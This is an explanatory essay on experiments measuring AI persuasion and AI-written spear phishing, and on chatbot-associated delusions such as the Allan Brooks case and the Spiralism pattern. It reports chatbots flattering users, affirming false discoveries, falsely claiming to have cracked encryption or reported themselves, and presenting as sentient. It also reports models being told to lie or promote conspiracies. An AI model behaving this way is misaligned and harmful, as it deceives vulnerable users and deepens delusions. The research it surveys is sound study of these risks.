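A syndicate that replaces its captives with programs can talk to more people. It is harder to tell from the history of frauds and cults whether the syndicate would also win over people who now refuse, because nobody varied the number of members at the Unification Church's workshops to compare the results. Researchers can make such comparisons by giving only one of two persuaders a file on the listener, or by slowing a program down to human typing speed. Most of them study political opinions, since they can't ethically talk volunteers out of their savings, so applying their results to fraud takes care.

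### Does it help to know the person?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. According to an earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), each debate took about ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after.

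GPT-4 with the personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of raising agreement than a human opponent without it. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4 percent of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). But this comparison changes both the opponent and the data, so measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article called that difference statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. In the working paper's analysis, human debaters got no significant benefit from the same data.

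*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on far more participants. In it, 76,977 British adults chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the chat, they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation: giving the model the person's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that included such information, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation increased the shift in ratings by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

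Information mattered more. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Models did worse than with that basic instruction when they tried to appeal to the person's moral values or used deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

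The two results are compatible. A gain of 0.43 points is about 5 percent of the average effect in the British experiments (9.4 points). A 5 percent gain lies well inside Salvi's wide interval, and Salvi and colleagues had too few debates, roughly 150 per condition, to detect it.

The models without personal data weren't ignorant of the listener either. A participant who says he opposes a tax because his brother runs a shop has told the model what to talk about. The "unpersonalised" conversations therefore probably contained a good deal of tailoring already. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than a 200-word message it had written beforehand, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52 percent. (Some of that may be due to the conversations simply containing more words.)

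A con artist can also tailor things that these experiments kept fixed, such as the identity they assume, what they offer and when they ask. The models had to argue for a set conclusion about public policy. Personalisation may also affect how people treat an adviser, which a rating of one opinion would not measure. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information, and what a victim reveals matters a great deal to a con artist.

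### Phishing emails written for one person

Phishing experiments are closer to fraud because they measure whether people act. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through universities and split them into four groups. Ordinary spam got 12 percent of recipients to click a link. Emails from an AI tool that searched the web for each person's projects and colleagues, then wrote about those, got 54 percent, the same as emails by human experts. When a person checked the tool's work, the figure was 56 percent.

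However, the experts wrote only one email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, and sent it to their whole group of about 25. Individual tailoring did no better than a single message that suited nearly every student. The groups were too small to rule out a fairly large difference, since a result of 54 percent among 25 people could easily come from a true rate of 35 to 70 percent. Participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails from the study, so they had more reason than most people to click.

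The saving in labour is much clearer. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research a person and write to them by hand, although they timed only four cases. At $7.25 an hour, that work costs about $4.10, a hundred times the roughly four cents it cost to use the tool. The experts' shared email was cheap too, but it would have failed with a mixed group of nurses, plumbers and pensioners. Automated tailoring is most valuable when the targets have little in common, as in Herley's example of 20 groups that each need a separate scheme.

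The writing itself had improved quickly. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes an earlier round in which emails from GPT-4 got 30 to 44 percent of recipients to click, and emails that experts wrote by hand got 69 to 79 percent. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) puts the averages at 37 and 74 percent among 112 participants. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) covered about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation and found AI-written emails at least as effective as human ones. These click rates don't apply to everyone. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 12 of 108 older people fell for at least one AI-written email.

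### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

If ordinary swindlers lack talent, a program might supply it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled groups of people, including random members of the public and competitive debaters. In the first three of its four experiments, participants chatted by text for about 14 minutes on one of ten British policy questions and were not told whether they were talking to a person. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Every group except the members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

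| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

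The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate information had not made it significantly more persuasive. So lying doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. But someone selling a fake investment has few true facts to offer, so he benefits if false claims work about as well.

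The experiment probably exaggerates how much a scam compound would gain from AI's speed. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, but compound workers paste from scripts all day, so they already have part of the models' speed advantage.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, tried to get donations for the charity. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers also had to work by text and might have done better in person.

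Many of the persuaders held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that they became less effective. But they worked for hours rather than months, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. Someone who has to pose as Ella for 16 hours a day may well tire.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This would matter little to a swindler, who needs the victim to believe him only until the money arrives, but a guru needs belief to last, so he or his followers have to keep persuading people.

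### Eight weeks of hints

A program could also influence people slowly, without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot to test this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and after four weeks of ordinary use they randomly divided 3,160 of them into two groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other group kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

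The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its uncertainty interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

These users got very little slow influence, so the result is weak evidence that it doesn't work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The average user had two or three conversations that mentioned it, and in each the sentences naming the policy typically totaled 54 words. Over eight weeks, that comes to roughly 130 words, compared with 212 in the one open conversation.

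More hints might not have helped much. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much weaker, word for word, than a sustained argument. The open conversation also had the advantage that people answered the final survey straight afterwards. But in the 2025 British experiments, around 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, which is still four times the effect of the hints.

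Users who received the hints were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it. A company that wants to steer its customers' politics would have to weigh these drawbacks against a very small gain.

Persuasion about love, money and faith differs from these experiments. A romance scammer doesn't have to wait for someone to mention the economy, because affection is the subject from the first week and the mark brings it up too. The investment comes later, but every earlier message builds the trust it depends on. A guru's followers ask him openly what to believe, so talking to him resembles the 21-point conversation more than the hints. No one yet knows whether having such a conversation every day would have a cumulative effect.

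Averages can also hide the people who matter most to a fraudster. Suppose a chatbot moved one user in 200 from one end of a five-point scale to the other, a shift of four points, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by 0.02 points, less than half of the 0.05 that Velez and colleagues measured. A political campaign could ignore that, but a fraudster who won over one person in 200 would be doing extremely well. For comparison, the Unification Church kept only 4 percent of its workshop guests for two years.

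### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. They check what they hear against what they already believe, weigh the reasons given for it and keep track of who has been reliable. When they are unsure, they tend to reject the message. Mercier holds that most propaganda and advertising fails unless it agrees with what people already think or want.

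If Mercier is right, most people who ignore a scammer would also ignore a more talented one, and the scammer's limited time was never what protected them. That fits Herley's guess that perhaps one person in 10,000 would ever fall for the Nigerian letter. But there could still be a great deal of fraud, because a scammer whose conversations take little time or money can profit even if nearly everyone turns him down.

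*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the audience's attention is limited too, and that participants in experiments have already agreed to listen. In the American midterm elections of 2026, one campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted answered its chatbots. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli also found no sign of a late swing towards the Republicans, who did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements. The absence of a swing is weak evidence because so many things affect an election, but the response rate is informative.

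For every 100,000 people contacted, that rate gives 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. That is too few for a campaign that needs half the electorate, but it might be plenty for a romance-baiting syndicate looking for people who will talk to a stranger for an hour. Scammers also look for people who are lonely or worried, who may have more attention to spare than the average voter.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Con artists mostly manipulate, which limits what most of these experiments can show about them. One field test came closer to manipulation. As Linch recounts, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities,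 including that of a trauma counsellor, and were more persuasive than about 98 percent of human users. Members of that forum want to hear arguments, so the program didn't have to compete for their attention.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A believer in a conspiracy theory often knows dozens of supposed facts about it, and friends run out of answers or patience. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people explained in their own words why they believed in a theory, and GPT-4 responded to those reasons. According to Linch, belief fell by 20 percent and the effect was still there two months later. The experiment didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders. Velez and colleagues cite an average fall of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations, so the result doesn't rest on one study.

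People in these experiments gave up false beliefs when they heard good reasons, which might seem to support Mercier. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that either argued against it or argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of model changed people's beliefs substantially, and neither was consistently more persuasive. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and came away trusting AI more.

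Some of the results are encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction undid the harm done when the model promoted it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a swindler would not tell his model to be accurate, and he can choose one that doesn't refuse.

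A family could use the same abilities to help someone who is being drawn into a fraud or a high-control group. A program could go through the evidence again at any hour, long after a relative would have lost patience and given up. The main difficulty is getting the person to agree to the conversation. The participants in these trials had no lover or teacher telling them that anyone who raised doubts was jealous or an enemy. A program may therefore be most useful early, while the person is still unsure and willing to check.

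### What each limit was worth

Of the advantages researchers have tested, tailoring arguments to a personal file helped least, making political conversations about 5 percent more persuasive. Tailoring would help a phisher more if the targets had little in common. Having information at hand added about 40 percent. The coached debaters moved people 9.7 points, and an AI at full speed moved them 13.8. In the fundraising test, the AI did three times as well as the professionals, although only pennies were at stake.

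The number of conversations mattered far more than extra time or tailoring. Someone who holds 14-minute conversations without a break gets through 34 in an eight-hour day. If that person costs $100 a day and a program costs ten cents a conversation, nearly seven times what Squire paid, the same money buys 1,000 conversations with the program, about 30 times as many. A con artist who used a program only to improve his own conversations would therefore gain much less than one who let it talk to everybody. This suggests that people were safe mainly because nobody had time to approach them, and less because those who did lacked skill.

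Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of patience. Velez's users spent eight weeks with a chatbot that rarely raised its subject, and the volunteers in Gressel's texting experiment knew their new friends for seven days. Some people now talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months, about their marriages or their place in the universe, and no ethics board would let a researcher assign volunteers to do that.

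## Chatbots as spiritual guides: attention without limit

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi because his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. Within two weeks, he believed he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's banks, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He had no history of mental illness, and no con artist was involved.

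The New York Times analysed his transcript in a report that also ran as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. (Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, puts the length at 19 days.)

### From pi to a world emergency

The flattery began on the first evening. Brooks said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

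Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler he and his friends joked he would hire one day. It wrote programs he couldn't read and falsely told him they had cracked standard encryption. It then urged him to warn the authorities and drafted his messages to the National Security Agency and others. When hardly anyone replied, it said this was because his findings were too serious.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later ran the company's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him by calling him unique in 91 percent.

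The people around Brooks gave him only partial protection. His best friend thought he might be onto something and got drawn in too. His older brother told him to snap out of it. ChatGPT expressed sympathy over his brother's reaction and offered to help Brooks write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot. It first replied that if his theory worked he would be a genius of almost unprecedented ability, which he took as encouragement. On 24 May he described the claims more neutrally, and Gemini replied that the chance they were true was close to zero. He spent half an hour copying each chatbot's answers into the other until ChatGPT wrote that the discoveries were not real. It then wrote that it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which it could not do.

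Gemini probably helped because it had not taken part in the conversation with ChatGPT. When the Times reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, continue from excerpts of that conversation, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

Brooks later helped build a support group called the Human Line with Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach whose relative had spent three weeks in hospital after coming to believe that ChatGPT was sentient. The group has about 200 members, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). One of them, James, had spent $900 on a computer to try to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still trying when he read about Brooks in the Times and, a few paragraphs in, recognised his own story. James was alone with his chatbot but could still read a newspaper, while the defectors from Peoples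 Temple had no such way of reaching people in Jonestown.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 and now works full time for the Human Line, so he has an interest in how people see his case. But the transcript supports the main facts.

### Spiralism

Many other users were having mystical conversations with ChatGPT that spring, and the conversations were oddly similar. Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, and called the ideas Spiralism. Spiralism is a loose mixture of spirals, "recursion", enlightenment and the awakening of AI minds.

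In a typical case, someone came to believe in April that their chatbot had woken up. In May they introduced it on Reddit, along with a long manifesto it had written, and called the two of them a "dyad". They then started a project, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. Many people also shared "seeds", short texts that others could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar character. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. By July some users were posting almost nothing they had written themselves.

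CivAI's later explainer, *Parasitic AI*, puts the share of cases that reached the project stage at about 30 percent. That is higher than the history of the Unification Church would suggest. Lofland and Stark's converts worked for the faith only once they had daily contact with members, while these users had daily contact only with a program. But most of their work was posting online, which takes much less commitment than giving up a career.

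Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she says she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Nobody can check that guess, because her sample could not include people who kept their conversations private. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, so the list may partly describe the people who post in such forums. Lopez thinks most of the relationships did some harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly benign.

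Lopez suspects that the chatbot characters may be pursuing interests of their own, since people with very different backgrounds ended up posting about the same things. There could be more ordinary explanations, since the users were mostly talking to the same model, GPT-4o, and some had started from someone else's seed. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the Rolling Stone reporter Miles Klee points out that such models are trained on a vast amount of scripture and fringe spirituality. Copying can't explain everything, because some users were upset to find that strangers had "stolen" their insights. But Lopez also found a few characters that opposed Spiralism and seemed to reflect users who opposed it, which suggests that the user had a good deal of influence.

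One commenter objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that someone who sincerely believes a trapped, conscious being has asked for help will naturally spread its messages, as Christians spread the Bible. Lopez replied that a sincere host can still have a parasite, and that much of these users' motive was the self-importance the chatbot had encouraged.

### Why these conversations run away

The process starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. This comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that praise them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages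 showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The study included only logs that showed delusions and didn't compare them with logs from ordinary users, so we can't tell from these figures how much more flattery the 19 received than other users do.

A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated user who updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose a man gives his theory a 10 percent chance of being right, and the chatbot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. If he takes them for a fair sample, he will raise his estimate to 78 percent (from odds of 1:9 to 32:9). If the chatbot left out five other facts that counted equally against the theory, his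 estimate should still be 10 percent.

The conversation then makes things worse. A model produces each reply from the text so far, so after a week of claims about world-changing discoveries, another such claim fits better than a suggestion to get some sleep. In early 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats, so even a new conversation no longer started fresh. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer models continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals. The newer models still showed many of the same behaviours, several of which became more frequent when the model had more of the earlier conversation.

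A human listener would have given up long before this. At the speed of the debaters in Hackenburg's experiments, a person would have needed about 490 of the 504 hours in those 21 days to write the million words ChatGPT sent Brooks. Even people who love someone run out of patience. Marie, a member of the Human Line whose mother has become close to a chatbot, told NPR that she worried about raising the subject yet again with her husband and friends.

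Finally, the user hears less from other people. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the belief, the relationship deepens and the user withdraws further. The belief may also require secrecy. James hid his plan from OpenAI because he thought the company would shut the chatbot down. His friends knew he had an AI project but not what he believed about it.

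How much each of these steps matters is unclear. In Moore's logs, conversations went on much longer after affectionate messages. Affection may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also express more of it. Someone who is manic, sleeping three hours a night and full of ideas, will also talk for longer to whoever is available.

### How common it is

The most quoted estimate of how many chatbot users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI, the company with the most data. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) discusses how OpenAI's models respond to users in distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's estimate that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show such signs. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week.

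Outsiders can't verify the figure, and it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. If the 800 million users resembled the general population, about 2.7 million of them would have it. The 560,000 could consist entirely of people who were unwell before they used ChatGPT. The count could also leave out people like Brooks, if their messages read like enthusiasm for mathematics.

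*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 people (0.013 percent) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The true number is probably higher, because it counted a case only if a clinician had written about AI in the notes, and few clinicians would have thought to ask about it in 2023.

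Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013 percent agrees with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.01 percent looks like a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line support group through a web form, about half of them on behalf of someone else. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. A third of all the reports mentioned a relationship breaking down, and four described a suicide. The study helps show what bad cases look like, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because everyone in the sample had sought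 out somewhere to report harm and nobody verified the accounts.

So severe cases seem to be rare as a share of users, but they could still affect many people. If one in 100,000 of the 800 million users became seriously deluded because of a chatbot, that would be 8,000 people. None of these studies could detect or rule out a rate that low.

### Prior illness and ordinary religion

Some critics think the chatbot is mostly incidental. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts how people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century. An earlier generation complained of satellites. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions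 were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking drugs. He had taken the drugs before the chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

The larger studies partly support the critics. Of Bergson's 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The chatbot amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. In Morrin's study, 32 percent of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure is almost certainly too low because the form for relatives didn't ask about psychiatric history. Among people who reported on themselves, the share was 55 percent.

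However, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. A sceptical listener may matter most to someone who is just becoming ill. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) write in *You're Not Crazy* that it is unclear how often such cases are new illness and how often they are old illness getting worse. Clinicians can disagree even about one person. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, while Brooks's own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

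A user's earlier illness also doesn't settle whether a safeguard has disappeared. A man in the early stages of mania could always find someone to listen to his theory of everything for an evening, but he would have struggled to find someone to listen for 300 hours. He might have filled notebooks instead and become just as ill. Nobody has yet compared similar people with and without a chatbot.

Another criticism is that much of this is simply religion. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* says that psychiatrists don't count any widely held belief as a delusion, so a man who thinks demons are attacking him is ill unless he comes from a culture where many people think so. Religion scholars told Klee that people have been declaring themselves prophets since ancient times. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a group of users who report spiritual awakenings that clinicians don't regard as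 illness, though the experience can still be destabilising.

This seems right for many of Lopez's milder cases, where "harm" may be the wrong word, but it doesn't explain the marriages that ended as well. A Buddhist chaplain told Klee that religion is supposed to connect people with one another, and a private revelation from a chatbot often does the opposite.

### Gurus who offer copies of themselves

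These users came to their beliefs by accident, but a guru could produce the same kind of conversation on purpose. An essay by Pollak (2026), a psychiatrist at King's College London who also worked on the Morrin study, describes how this might happen. He calls the essay largely speculation.

Pollak notes that access to gurus has always been limited. People waited for months in an ashram or a megachurch for a glimpse of the leader. Coercive control, which means dominating someone's daily life through alternating affection, threats and isolation, also takes so much work that one leader can keep it up with only a limited number of disciples. A chatbot that imitates the leader removes both limits. Each follower could talk to a copy all night, and the copy would remember everything they had said about their family and their doubts. It could be affectionate for hours and then, at 3 a.m., tell the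 follower that they are worthless unless they purify themselves and cut off their relatives.

He predicts "microcults", in which each follower is alone with a personal copy of the guru, and paid tiers that promise deeper truths. Police would have no compound to enter, and outsiders would have no group to notice and worry about. The only defence he can think of is a market so full of artificial gurus that none becomes established, and he doesn't expect that to happen.

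A guru who wanted to give each of 10,000 followers ten minutes would need about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days. A program could hold all 10,000 conversations for $150 if each cost the same as one of Squire's simulated furniture sales.

The products so far are much tamer than the forecast, and neither of the two examples here involves anything like coercive control. Pollak's nearest example is the Architect, a chatbot that the online spiritual teacher Robert Edward Grant offers to his followers, and he says only that it "sort-of" fits. The other is DeepakChopra.ai, from the wellness author Deepak Chopra. Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger* (2025) reports that it gave generic advice on meditation and mindfulness when asked about spiritual practices. The article mainly criticizes the chatbot's lack of accountability, since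 a traditional guru has obligations to students and belongs to a tradition that can hold him to them.

Copies may also be weaker than Pollak fears, because they don't offer the company of other believers or the scarce attention that Raniere's inner circle competed for. Still, Maria Duval's customers kept paying a psychic who never read their letters, so some people would probably be content with a copy that reads what they write.

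Pollak may also be wrong that such cults would be invisible. The conversations would be in writing, and Brooks was able to hand over his entire transcript. Many Spiralists also went public on Reddit.

### A guide with no plan

Unlike a guru, an ordinary chatbot has no scheme. Jones wanted obedience, and Raniere wanted women and free labour. ChatGPT had no use for Brooks's savings and no group for him to join. James spent $900 on computer equipment. Joe Alary, another member of the Human Line, spent more than $25,000 on equipment over five months, though nobody had planned to profit from his delusion.

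The user also does much of the leading. Brooks supplied the idea that numbers change over time and kept asking what else his theory could do. One of Moore's participants asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, got one, and pasted it into one conversation after another. Unlike a guru, who steers people towards what he wants, a chatbot develops whatever ideas they bring, which is why one man ended up with a theory of cryptography and another with a plan to become pope.

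A chatbot's lack of a plan doesn't make it safer for everyone. Scammers drop people who have no money, and gurus have little use for people who can't work or recruit, which protects people who are poor or unwell. A chatbot has no such reason to stop talking to them. Brooks started on the free version and soon subscribed for $20 a month, or about seven cents an hour over 300 hours of use.

The company behind the chatbot has its own interests. Brooks's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI's Andrea Vallone told the Times that the company wants people to come back regularly rather than stay for hours. That is plausible, because a subscriber who talks all day for a flat fee costs more to serve. But a user who feels that he can't live without the product is also less likely to cancel.

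### What one company can switch off

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people so heavily that many complained. The company withdrew the update within days. Nobody could have made a human guru like Jones less grandiose overnight, let alone a thousand like him. A company can change the behaviour of every copy of its chatbot at once, but this also means that a bad update reaches every user.

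OpenAI went further on 7 August, when it released GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, and withdrew GPT-4o. Lopez saw Spiralism decline noticeably that month, and people began to return to their old interests. In October the company announced that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut unsatisfactory responses to distressed users by 65 to 80 percent. By its own measure, it had taken only a few months to improve how it responded to distress in a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people.

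The withdrawal may not fully explain what happened in August. The Times published Brooks's story that month, and James was probably not the only reader who recognised himself in it. In most of the dated reports in Morrin's study, the harm began between April and September 2025, which fits the idea that GPT-4o was especially risky. But the form closed in February 2026, so people whose troubles began later had less time to notice and report them.

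The withdrawal also hurt people. Members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals in the days before the change, and many users grieved as they would for a friend or lover. Some of them had presumably got nothing but comfort from GPT-4o. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. Although a company can switch off a guide that millions of people love, the backlash may be too damaging for it to do so.

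Chatbot developers also face public pressure to make their products safer. In December 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, 42 state attorneys general wrote to them to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. Officials can reach the makers of most chatbots that people use by writing to a few companies, but they could not write to every guru.

OpenAI has this control only over its own products. Spiralists saved descriptions of their characters, which they called "spores", and pasted them into other companies' chatbots. One reported that the same character reappeared in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. OpenAI could not stop a guru who ran a copy of himself on a downloadable model, or a scammer who used one, and the guru would be the person best placed to switch his copy off.
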